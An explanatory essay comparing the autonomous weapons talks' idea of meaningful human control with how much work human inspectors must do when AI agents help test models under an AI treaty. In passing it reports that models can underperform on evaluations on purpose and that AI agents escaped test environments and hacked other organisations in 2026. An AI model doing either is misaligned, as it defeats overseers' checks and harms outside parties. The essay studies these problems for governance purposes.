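# Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons as a model for deciding what human inspectors must do in AI treaty inspections

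## What were the autonomous weapons talks about, and why compare them with AI inspections?

An autonomous weapon can identify, select and attack a target without intervention by a human operator. A common example is a drone that circles over an area, searches for radar transmitters and dives on one it detects. Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss whether international law should restrict such weapons. Much of the discussion has been about what people must still do when a weapon could operate without them. Many campaigners want a rule requiring "meaningful human control", an idea from 2013 that people must keep more than nominal control over each use of force.

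A similar problem is coming up for AI itself. If states sign an agreement limiting AI models' capabilities, somebody will have to test whether models stay within the limits, and AI systems can already do part of this testing. How much of it a human inspector would have to do in person is an open question. The weapons talks are probably governments' longest attempt to settle this kind of question, so their drafts and failures are a natural place to look for help.

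### The treaty and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty from 1980. All of its restrictions on weapons are in separate protocols. The five so far cover weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left after a war. A state that joins the treaty must accept at least two protocols and is bound only by those it accepts. For a new protocol, the parties first agree on a text together, and each government then decides whether to join. The protocol takes effect six months after the twentieth government joins.

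In the first round, the consensus rule let a single party block a text that everyone else supported. Consensus in UN practice means that no party formally objects, so silence counts as agreement. The CCW has 128 parties. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, an overwhelming majority at the November 2026 review conference wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, but Russia objected and the conference settled for a weaker mandate. The same account says the CCW has passed no new law on weapons in 30 years. That leaves out the 2003 protocol on unexploded munitions, but that protocol mostly covers cleanup after conflicts and bans no weapon.

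Consensus also affects how much weight a document from the talks carries. A report the parties adopt by consensus contains only what the least willing of them would accept. When they cannot agree, the chair may publish a summary instead. These summaries are often more informative, but they do not commit any government to anything.

### From expert meetings to a draft text

Digital Watch's history of the talks, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, traces them to 2013, when the CCW's parties asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts. Such meetings took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The 2016 review conference then created the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the Group), which first met in November 2017. Despite its name, the Group is open to every party to the treaty, and states outside the treaty, international organisations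 and campaign groups may also attend.

The Group agreed early on general principles but not on what to do about them. In its 2017 report, it affirmed that the existing law of war applies fully to all weapon systems, and in its 2019 report it called human judgement essential to using autonomous weapons lawfully. By 2018 the Group was considering four options: a binding treaty, a political declaration, more discussion of existing obligations, or no further legal measures, on the view that the law was already clear enough. Much the same list appears in the records for 2020, 2021 and 2022. The Group ended its 2020 round without an agreed report on substance, and in 2021 it again failed to reach consensus on its conclusions.

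In 2023 the parties got drafting started by telling the Group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An "instrument" can be a treaty or a declaration with no legal force, so governments that opposed a treaty could help write the text without conceding that it would ever bind them. This left the hardest question, whether the text would be legally binding, open throughout the drafting.

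Work under this mandate ran from 2024 to 2026. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" of draft elements that he revised repeatedly as delegations commented. It used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" rather than the campaigners' "meaningful human control". According to Digital Watch, by November 2024 the text included a ban on using autonomous weapons that operate without such judgement and control. Schedules from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, show two five-day sessions for the Group in 2026. It had the same number in 2024 and 2025, which makes only about thirty days of formal meetings in three years. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) urged the parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The Group adopted a final report by consensus in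 September 2026 that included a description of what an autonomous weapon is, but it left the content of human control unsettled.

### The three rules a weapon's user must follow

The drafts build on international humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought. This law applies to every weapon, and the UN General Assembly affirmed in the same resolution that it covers autonomous ones. So the argument in Geneva is more about whether anyone can comply with the law while a machine picks the targets than about whether the law applies. Three of the law's rules matter most.

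- Distinction: attackers may direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians. A gunner may shell an ammunition depot but may not aim at the block of flats next to it.
- Proportionality: attackers must hold back if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Killing one sentry does not justify bringing down an occupied block of flats.
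- Precautions in attack: attackers must take feasible steps to check the target and to spare civilians. A commander who can bomb a bridge at night, when nobody is crossing, should not do it at rush hour.

A machine might follow some of these rules better than others. Telling a tank from a bus is mostly a matter of recognition, which software does well in uncluttered places. But proportionality requires weighing lives against military advantage. The two have no common unit, and the answer can change within minutes as people move.

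The chair's summary of the 2020 round, as Digital Watch reports it, listed as a possible basis for consensus that humanitarian law places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not machines". If that is right, improving the software would not settle which person had complied with the law or broken it, even if the weapon made fewer mistakes than any soldier. The 2019 report had already affirmed that states and individuals remain responsible at all times.

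### AI evaluations, and who might inspect them

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Testers might give a model several hundred laboratory problems to see whether it could help a novice make a pathogen, or put it in a simulated office to see whether it deceives its employer. An evaluation agent is an AI system that carries out steps of such a test on another model, such as writing the problems, running them or grading the answers.

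An inspectorate would be an international body that checks whether states and developers keep an AI agreement, but none exists. Suppose states agreed to withhold any model that gives substantial help with biological weapons until its developer had added safeguards. The inspectorate would get access to a model, have it tested and report a finding, meaning a statement of fact such as the model's measured score. Somebody would then have to make a compliance judgement by deciding whether the finding shows a breach. The breach could be debatable even if the score is accurate, for example because the developer had fixed the fault before release.

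A small technical literature covers how states might trust such a finding. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, name three difficulties. The inspectors must know that the model they are testing is the one the developer actually uses. The developer must keep its model secret, and the inspectors must keep their test questions secret. And the test must measure what it is meant to measure.

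For the first two difficulties, they propose running the test inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and reveals the data to neither. The chip can compute a short digital fingerprint of the model during the test. If the model in public use has the same fingerprint, it is the same model. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand attack by a well-resourced government, and they rated this part as one to four years from being ready. They were more pessimistic about the third difficulty. A developer can make a model underperform on purpose, or the model can do so itself, and with sufficiently advanced systems it may be impossible to prove that this has not happened.

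Scher and Thiergart's scheme uses international inspectors mainly as a fallback, who could watch the developer's staff run the tests if secure chips are not available. In the long run they expect technical methods to be preferable, because an inspector with enough access to be sure of the result also has enough access to steal something. They suggest that rival states might jointly build an "evaluations bot", which would examine a model in depth and release only a non-sensitive result. They think both sides may find it easier to trust such a bot than to trust people who work for a foreign government. This may surprise readers familiar with the Geneva weapons talks, where the human is supposed to be the safeguard against the machine. Scher and Thiergart treat human inspectors as partly a risk, and think a machine might be the safeguard if it proves competent, trustworthy and hard to manipulate.

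In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat checking evaluation results as one of several verification tasks. A verifier must also confirm that a developer trained its models as claimed, that known data centres have no unexplained activity, and that nobody is hiding other data centres. They describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on hardware: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure power use and similar signals. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. The human layers could start soonest, because much of the hardware still has to be built or tested. Baker and colleagues also worry about verification tools that double as enforcement tools, such as a chip feature that could shut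 down a data centre, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

No agreement in force in December 2026 provides for international inspectors to test AI models, and there is no public sign of a negotiation on one. The closest that governments have come is a joint statement of September 2026, in which leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards and verify compliance. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. The call therefore lacks the United States and China, the two countries whose models such a body would most need to inspect. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers from both countries,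 explores how the two governments could turn shared goals into claims that each can check, and stresses that the mechanisms vary in maturity. American AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, but that is a national arrangement.

The closest working example is in the European Union. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose AI model to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information already gathered is not enough, or to investigate Europe-wide risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with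 fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows much more access than outside testers usually get. A request may cover a model's source code, its weights (the numbers produced by training that define the model) and the infrastructure that hosts it, with access up to the level that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can make the provider switch off logging that would record what the testers do. It must check each expert's independence, including contracts with any provider over at least the previous twelve months. A provider has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings before the Commission can impose a fine, which keeps the findings somewhat separate from the compliance judgement.

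These safeguards all concern access, independence, secrecy and the right to reply. The regulation's chapter on evaluations has no rule about how much of the testing an expert may hand over to an AI agent. An expert who started an agent and signed its report would seem to comply with the chapter, as would one who ran every test personally.

No real case has yet required anyone to settle the issue. After AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations in the summer of 2026, the Commission sent both companies requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing their replies in early December, and that formal investigations were possible that month or in January. The EU is also an imperfect stand-in for a treaty inspectorate, because the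 Commission supervises companies that want to sell in its market, whereas treaty inspectors would deal with governments, some of them hostile to each other and able to refuse entry.

### The shared question

Autonomous weapons and AI inspections raise the same question of which parts of a task a person must still do when a machine can do all of it. In both cases, a series of technical steps leads to a decision with legal consequences, and someone must be accountable for that decision. The comparison may well fail in places, for example because an inspector can rerun a doubtful test but nobody can rerun a missile strike.

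"Keep a human in the loop" is too vague for either field, because a person can be involved in a task in very different ways. It helps to distinguish four levels of involvement, from most to least demanding.

| Level | What the person does | Example from an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Perform | Does the task | An inspector interviews the engineer who trained the model |
| Approve | Authorises the result before it takes effect | An agent drafts a finding, and an inspector decides whether it goes into the report |
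| Audit | Checks a sample afterwards | An agent grades 10,000 answers, and an inspector regrades 200 of them |
| Delegate | Leaves the task to the agent | An agent converts test logs into a common format |

An inspector who reads the evidence behind a draft finding and can send it back is approving it. If the same inspector has an afternoon to review four hundred draft findings, no access to the logs, and a superior who expects signatures by five, the written procedure looks the same, but the approval is nominal. Nominal approval is a human sign-off without the time, information or authority to reach a different decision. A soldier with three seconds to veto a target on a screen may be in the same position.

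## What does "meaningful human control" require, according to its supporters and critics?

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a response to a British defence minister, who told the House of Lords in March 2013 that weapons would always operate under human control. In *Killer Robots* (2013), the campaign group Article 36 welcomed this promise but asked the government to explain what it meant. The group argued that somebody always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, and that this alone is not enough control. It also pointed to a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine paper, which described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as a small technical step, and "entirely legal" if the software properly assessed rules such as distinction and proportionality. Article 36 wanted a stricter standard, which it called meaningful human control over individual attacks.

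People soon shortened "meaningful human control over individual attacks" to "meaningful human control". UNIDIR, in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* (2014), warned that readers could now take the phrase to mean control over whole weapon systems, over their critical functions or over individual attacks. Some supporters found the vagueness useful. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) said the phrase's "constructive ambiguity" makes dialogue easier, but admitted that its substance still needed a lot of work. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, worried that an undefined phrase would become a platitude that only seemed to resolve the problem. Lawyers still dispute what it means, according to *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025).

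An example makes the rival accounts easier to compare. A commander launches two loitering munitions, drones of the kind described at the start, to search for enemy air-defence radars. Each destroys itself when it dives on a target. She limits the first to one hour and an area of ten square kilometres. The second may search anywhere for as long as it can stay in the air. Nobody confirms the target before either one strikes.

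### What the person must know and do

Article 36's proposal had three requirements. First, the operator and the planners need to know what is in the target area, why the weapon has picked out a particular object, what the mission is for, and what the weapon will do there, both immediately and later. Second, a person must take a positive action to start the attack. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. An attack may include several objects, but Article 36 thought control would stop being meaningful if a weapon carried out multiple attacks that each needed new consideration of the target and its surroundings.

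It also objected to the idea that proportionality is a technical problem that better software could solve. Nobody can say exactly where civilian harm becomes excessive, so each attacker must make a moral judgement, and the law develops as people argue over those judgements. On this view, leaving the judgements to machines would change the nature of the law even if the machines performed well.

Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, the managing partner of Article 36, expanded the idea in a briefing for the 2016 expert meeting. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, start from two premises: that a machine applying force with no human control at all is unacceptable, and that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer suggests it isn't really in control either. They then list what control depends on:

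- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the place where it will operate.
- Someone acts while that information is still current, and there is some way to intervene in time.
- Particular people are accountable, to a certain standard.

Roff and Moyes require human control at the tactical level, where someone has to make a legal judgement about a specific attack. Under their standard, a general's order to destroy the enemy's radars would not count as control over each strike, and a weapon must not move from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to.

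The one-hour launch could meet these demands. The commander can study recent images of ten square kilometres, and most of what she learns will probably still be true an hour later. The unlimited launch doesn't meet them, mainly because she has too little information. Airports and merchant ships use radar too, and she can't know what will be next to a radar in a place she hasn't studied. The rule against moving between attacks would matter for a drone carrying six missiles, but it makes no difference here because this munition destroys itself on its first target.

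Horowitz and Scharre, then both at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, propose a more permissive test. They imagine someone in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button each time a light bulb comes on, without knowing anything about the target or the consequences. Under their test, operators must instead make informed, conscious decisions, and know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful. The weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, must also make effective control possible.

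Horowitz and Scharre argue that meaningful human control shouldn't require more control than soldiers have ever had over their weapons. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, another campaign group, had proposed in 2014 that a commander needs full awareness of the target area and a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that even a stone from a sling can't be called back. Fighter pilots fire at aircraft they know only from sensor data, and at least 30 countries have defensive systems that can shoot down incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. They argue that an operator who understands how a weapon behaves and where it shouldn't be used can control it even if it can't be recalled.

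The one-hour launch passes Horowitz and Scharre's test with or without a recall button. Roff and Moyes would want some means of intervention, but they allow it to come from another system or process, and a self-destruct timer might be enough. Horowitz and Scharre set no maximum time or area, so the unlimited launch fails their test only if the commander knows too little to judge whether it is lawful. She almost certainly knows too little, because the munition could end up anywhere.

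### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision

The most practical account comes from a project that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) ran with SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, begin with what makes autonomous weapons unusual: the person who activates one doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. To make up for this, the user must have reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects and must exercise judgement and intent in each specific attack. They describe three kinds of measures that help:

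- Limits on the weapon restrict its types of target, its operating time and area, and the damage it can do. They may include a fail-safe that shuts it down if it strays.
- Limits on the environment keep civilians away from it, for example through fences, warnings or an exclusion zone for ships and aircraft.
- Human-machine interaction lets a trained person supervise the weapon, step in and switch it off.

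Most uses would need all three limits, in a mix that depends on the circumstances. For example, supervision may fail if an enemy can jam the radio link, so the other two limits have to be tighter.

The commander's limits of one hour and ten square kilometres constrain only the weapon, and whether they are enough depends on what is in the area. A bridge is a lawful target only in some circumstances, but an air-defence radar is military by nature, so the limited launch might need no supervision in an empty desert. Over a town, a lorry carrying a radar could park beside a block of flats at any minute, so Boulanin and colleagues' approach would require somebody to watch and be able to call the munition off. The unlimited launch fails almost everywhere, because a longer flight over a larger area makes the effects harder to foresee and nobody can clear civilians from an area that has no boundary.

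Radars are also an easier case than people. A soldier can become protected from attack at any moment by surrendering or being wounded, so Boulanin and colleagues think weapons that target people are likely to need close human involvement in all circumstances.

Experts can agree on these measures but disagree about why they matter. At the project's 2019 workshop, some participants thought better technology could eventually make much of the control unnecessary. Others thought the law requires people to make the judgements, no matter how good the machine becomes. Horowitz and Scharre describe a similar split over whether meaningful human control is a means of obeying existing law or a separate duty. If it is a separate duty, a weapon that complied with every other rule could still be illegal.

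People who supervise a reliable machine stop paying attention, and they struggle to catch up when something goes wrong. Boulanin and colleagues cite the American Patriot air-defence system, which was involved in two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003. Its commander asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". They also warn that a weapon is in effect autonomous if its operators rubber-stamp the targets a machine proposes, even if it is remote-controlled on paper.

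Article 36's more recent position is close to this. In its comments on the *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'*, it welcomed limits on target types, duration, area and scale, but said the draft had two major gaps. The draft did not deal properly with weapons that target people, and it did not clearly require users to understand the system and its likely effects where they use it. A commander who set the one-hour limit out of habit, without knowing how the munition distinguishes an air-defence radar from a ship's, would not meet that requirement.

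### Control as responsiveness to reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, take a more philosophical approach and set two conditions for control. The first, "tracking", is that the system's behaviour changes when the relevant human reasons change. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that they care more about this than about the causal link that engineers usually mean by control, as when a driver turns a wheel and the car turns. The second, "tracing", is that the system's action must lead back to at least one person, among its designers or users, with a proper moral understanding of it.

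A one-hour flight limit doesn't make the radar munition itself any more responsive to reasons, which is what tracking requires. Suppose the enemy moves a radar next to a hospital, which is a strong reason to hold fire. A munition that recognises only radar signals will dive on it anyway, whether its limit is an hour or a month, though the shorter limit makes this situation less likely. A munition that reliably noticed hospitals and held off might do better on tracking with no limits at all. The one-hour limit could still count towards tracking if the system includes the commander, because choosing a short flight over an empty area would then be how the whole system responds to reasons.

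Whether a system meets the tracking condition also depends on whose reasons matter. The commander may want the radar destroyed quickly, while the people living beside it want her to wait. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can agree on tracking as a condition and still disagree about whether a particular system meets it, because they disagree about which values the system should follow.

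Under tracing, a person can be responsible for an outcome because of what they did or knew earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time but is still to blame, because he chose to drink before driving. Similarly, the commander need not be watching when the munition strikes, provided that she understood what she was launching. In the unlimited case, she might understand that it could hit something she would never have approved. That may be enough to blame her, but tracing is not sufficient on its own because blaming her does not protect the people near the radar.

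### Is "control" the wrong word?

The United States prefers the term "judgement" to "control". Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) reports that American officials avoid "control" because it may suggest a tool that depends on constant human input. The US delegation told the Group that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgement, by reflexively approving the strikes it recommended. It added that people can also put their judgement into effect through automation. Engineers and lawyers who spend months deciding which signals the radar munition may attack could well exercise more judgement than a tired operator steering a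 weapon by hand.

Supporters reply that they never counted reflexive approval as control. Roff and Moyes exclude it in their second premise, and Horowitz and Scharre make the same point with the light bulb example. None of the supporters' accounts above requires constant steering either. The two sides actually disagree about how much judgement people can exercise in advance. The ICRC holds that control at the development stage alone is insufficient, because real battlefields vary too much. The munition's designers, for example, can't know about the lorry beside the flats. Roff and Moyes add that a general duty to obey the law is too flexible when the law's key terms are open to new interpretations.

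The American phrase would permit the one-hour launch and does not clearly forbid the unlimited one. "Appropriate" could mean very little human judgement if tests had shown that the munition does what commanders intend. The directive's detailed requirements are stricter. They include time constraints on operation and, as Firlej and Taeihagh note, a requirement that a weapon should stop or seek further human input if it can't complete an attack as its operator intended. The American vocabulary is also unsettled. Tan wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

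Merel Ekelhof, a researcher on military targeting, objects for a different reason. Most accounts describe one commander with one weapon, but she argues that armed forces spread control over a long targeting process. Before a planned air strike, for example, staff and lawyers may examine the target and a commander may authorise the attack, so the pilot who drops the bomb has not chosen what to hit. It would be odd to call the bomb uncontrolled because the pilot knew less than the planners.

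Boulanin and colleagues cite Ekelhof and accept much of this description, but argue that earlier involvement can't replace control at the point of use, where users must judge the specific attack, and that sharing out decisions may leave nobody feeling responsible. The radar example partly supports both sides. Planners who had studied the ten square kilometres for weeks would give the one-hour launch better control than a lone commander could, but if the munition could fly anywhere, most of their work would be about the wrong places.

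### Command instead of control

Some recent authors would give up the idea of control altogether. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) argues that people can't properly follow machines that act much faster or slower than human thought, or in large swarms. Her solution is modelled on advance care directives, in which patients record the treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Commanders could approve an "advance control directive" before deployment, after practising in simulations that slow down fast events and speed up slow ones. Devitt leaves the limits to the people who write each directive, so a directive might allow a flight much longer than an hour.

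*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) builds instead on mission command, a practice in many Western armies. The commander sets a mission's purpose and limits, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. The paper argues that direct control relies on communications an enemy can disrupt, and that it wastes the speed for which armies want autonomous systems.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional robot vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. Its commander tells it to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7% detour and the vehicle's message doesn't get through, but it goes ahead because the commander's overall intent was to save the soldier. The commander approves the detour partway through. Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success, and for an ambulance it probably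 is. But a radar munition with the same freedom might leave its ten square kilometres to attack a radar just outside, because its commander's intent was to protect her aircraft. If the radar turned out to be next to a school, she would be consulted too late to stop the attack.

Supporters of control had answered much of this before the command proposals appeared. Roff and Moyes argued in 2016 that treating weapons as agents rather than tools tends to undermine human legal judgement over each attack. When events move too fast for supervision, Boulanin and colleagues would tighten the limits on the weapon and its environment, whereas advocates of command would give the machine more discretion. Hepworth and colleagues themselves accept that the mutual trust behind mission command doesn't carry over to machines, and that keeping a machine within its commander's intent is still a technical and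 governance challenge. They would presumably reject a launch with no limits, since mission command needs some, but the limit could be a purpose, such as protecting aircraft until they return, with no fixed hour or area.

### What counts as one attack?

The disagreements about the munition partly depend on what counts as an "attack". Article 36 wanted control over each attack, but Roff and Moyes admit that the law doesn't specify in practical terms how far apart the targets may be or how long an attack may last. Lawyers also disagree about when an attack starts. On one view, it starts when the weapon detects or selects a target. By then the commander would have finished her part, and no human would be making a decision.

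Boulanin and colleagues think an attack starts when someone activates the weapon, because anything in its area that fits the target profile is in danger from then on. On this view, the one-hour launch is a single attack that the commander can assess beforehand. The unlimited launch is also a single attack, but before launching she would have to weigh the possible civilian harm everywhere the munition might go. She couldn't do this, which suggests that existing law already requires some limits.

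But a government could abuse the same reasoning by calling a month of strikes on radars across a whole country one attack, having a general authorise it once, and claiming that every strike was under human control. Roff and Moyes want an explicit control requirement largely to stop governments from stretching the word "attack" in this way. But they don't say how many hours or square kilometres would be too many, and neither does anyone else discussed here. The one-hour launch does well on most accounts because a person can plausibly know enough about ten square kilometres for an hour. Whether she could know enough about a hundred square kilometres for a day is a matter of judgement.

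## Which weapon functions did the Geneva drafts place under human judgement?

The Group's drafts contain no maximum area or flight time either. They describe what an autonomous weapon does, ban some of these weapons and set conditions for using the rest. By June 2026, almost the only task the text assigned to a human was assessing whether the weapon's use is legal, and lawyers can still argue about how much of that assessment a machine may do.

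### Critical functions and the early lists

Modern weapons automate many functions that raise no concern in Geneva, such as navigation, flight control and checking their own electronics. In 2014 the ICRC introduced the term "critical functions" for those that raise legal and ethical concerns. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by the legal scholar Sari (2026), traces how the list of critical functions changed. The ICRC first listed acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking a target. A year later it listed only selecting and attacking, and counted searching, detecting, identifying and tracking as parts of selection.

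The term identifies the functions that matter, but it doesn't specify what people should do about them. In its 2018 report, the Group took a wider view and listed six points in a weapon's life at which people act: political direction before development starts, research and development, testing and certification, deployment (with its training and command arrangements), use (including any decision to abort), and assessment afterwards. This resembles Ekelhof's point that armed forces spread control over many people.

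The list sets no minimum for any of its six points, so a government could show that its engineers, testers and lawyers had worked hard on a weapon and still have nobody involved when the weapon attacks. McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention*, separates the direct work of operating a weapon, such as assessing a target, aiming and pulling a trigger, from wider measures such as weapon reviews, training and rules of engagement. Most of the 2018 list consists of wider measures, although the dispute about autonomous weapons is mainly about their direct operation.

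In 2019 the Group adopted eleven guiding principles. Ten of them had already appeared in the 2018 report, and the new one was about human-machine interaction. Three principles concern the human role:

- People stay responsible for decisions to use a weapon, because accountability can't pass to a machine.
- Armed forces should operate these weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control.
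- Human-machine interaction should ensure that the weapon's use complies with the law. Its "quality and extent" depend on the operational context and on the weapon's characteristics and capabilities.

The other eight principles affirm that existing law applies and call for legal reviews, risk assessments and protection against theft and hacking. They suggest that the technology might help armed forces obey the law, warn against treating machines as people and against hampering peaceful technology, and endorse the CCW as the right place for the talks. A government could accept all eleven whether it wanted a person to approve every strike or only wanted a trained operator to switch the weapon on.

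### A plan with two tiers

The later drafts follow a two-tier plan that bans some autonomous weapons outright and restricts the others. Governments could support the plan and still disagree about what belongs in each tier. The ICRC would ban weapons that attack people directly and weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Eleven governments, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, proposed a more cautious version. Their draft articles, which appear in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, derive the prohibitions and other measures from existing humanitarian law.

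The restrictions were less contentious. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* says the Group had already concluded in 2023 that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations. The chair later told delegates, in a meeting transcribed by the United Nations, that he had assembled the 2024 rolling text as a synthesis of states' proposals. Article 36 (2025) recognised the two-tier structure in its rules on human control.

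### Identify, select and engage

The chair divided the rolling text into five "boxes". Box I describes the weapons that the text covers. In the version of 18 December 2025 (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025), an autonomous weapon is a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks.

Box I describes weapons that perform all three functions by themselves, which the rest of the text regulates and mostly permits. It does not reserve those functions for people. The wording mattered a great deal because the new rules do not cover weapons outside the description. Sari's account shows how often the wording changed.

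| Date | Author | What the weapon does without a person |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | ICRC | Acquires, tracks, selects and attacks |
| 2015 | ICRC | Selects (including identifies) and attacks |
| 2019 | The Group | Identifies, selects or engages |
| August 2024 | Rolling text | Identifies, selects and engages, or supports these tasks |
| November 2024 | Rolling text | Identifies and/or selects, and engages |
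| May 2025 | Rolling text | Selects and engages |
| December 2025 | Rolling text | Identifies, selects and engages |
| June 2026 | Rolling text | The same, unless people determine the specific target or group of targets |

If "and" joins the functions, the rules apply only to a weapon that performs all of them on its own, so each added function gives a government another reason to claim that its weapon is exempt. Suppose a drone finds tanks, ranks them and attacks, but a soldier taps "accept" before each strike. The government could say that the drone is not autonomous because the soldier selects the targets, even if the soldier accepts every one. The July 2024 draft, on which Article 36 (2024) commented, addressed this by also covering systems that need only nominal human input after activation, but later versions did not keep that protection.

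Supporters of a narrow description also had a reasonable worry about restricting weapons that armies already use lawfully, such as homing missiles that steer themselves to a target a pilot has chosen. The chair removed "identify" in May 2025 because he thought that selecting a target normally includes identifying it. Many delegations agreed, but others said that identification is a separate phase of targeting and that the shorter wording made it harder to distinguish autonomous weapons from other weapons. The ICRC then proposed restoring the verb, reversing its 2015 position. During the September 2025 session, the chair issued three papers on the problem in three days.

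Delegations meant different things by "identify", which was part of the trouble. Sari finds five senses in the Group's records. For the munition that searches for air-defence radars, identifying could mean noticing a signal, matching it to a stored list of enemy radars, concluding that the radar is a lawful target, confirming that it is the particular radar the commander chose earlier, or compiling the list before launch. A machine can easily do the matching, but much of the argument in Geneva has been about whether it can reach the legal conclusion.

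The December text brought "identify" back without defining it. To limit the problems this caused, the chair added a subparagraph under which a weapon still counts as autonomous even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. The rules therefore still cover the commander's munition, even though somebody wrote its list of radars. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that a few observers still thought this inadequate.

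The June 2026 version added an exclusion for attacks in which the personnel determine "the specific target or group of targets". A missile that homes in on one known radar is now clearly excluded, but a munition sent to look for unknown radars is still covered. A government might be tempted to call every radar in a valley a "group of targets", a phrase similar to the Pentagon directive's wording for semi-autonomous weapons. On Sari's reading, the exclusion wouldn't apply in that case, because the people planning the attack must determine the actual objects and not just their category.

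Sari would go back to "select and engage", with selection understood broadly, and pay more attention to which targeting tasks people complete before launch and which they leave to the weapon. This seems a better use of the Group's time than adding verbs to Box I, which could not settle what the soldier with the "accept" button must know or do.

### The bans and the five measures

Box III of the December text contains the rules, starting with the bans. States may not use autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering or that they can't otherwise use lawfully. They also may not use one if they can't anticipate and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires, or direct one at civilians. Most of this restates rules that apply to every weapon. An exception lets states keep a few unlawful weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. The chair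 said he had taken it from the treaty on cluster munitions, but according to Acheson, one participant objected that he had left out that treaty's reporting and transparency duties.

The December list omits the ban, recorded by Digital Watch in November 2024, on using weapons that operate without context-appropriate human judgement and control. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack such control. Without one, a critic of a weapon that nobody controls has to show that it breaks some other rule, for example because its effects are unpredictable.

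Human control appears instead among the restrictions. Paragraph 6 makes context-appropriate human judgement and control necessary for complying with the law, and under paragraph 7 states "should" ensure it through measures that include these five:

- A responsible chain of command and control operates the weapon. A human assesses the legal obligations, particularly as they relate to the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, and the users give due regard to ethics.
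- The people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects. They limit its types of targets, its operating time and area, and the number of engagements it can undertake by itself.
- The weapon can't significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during the mission.
- Someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself, or both.
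- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter, and its users direct it only at military objects, to reduce the risk to civilians.

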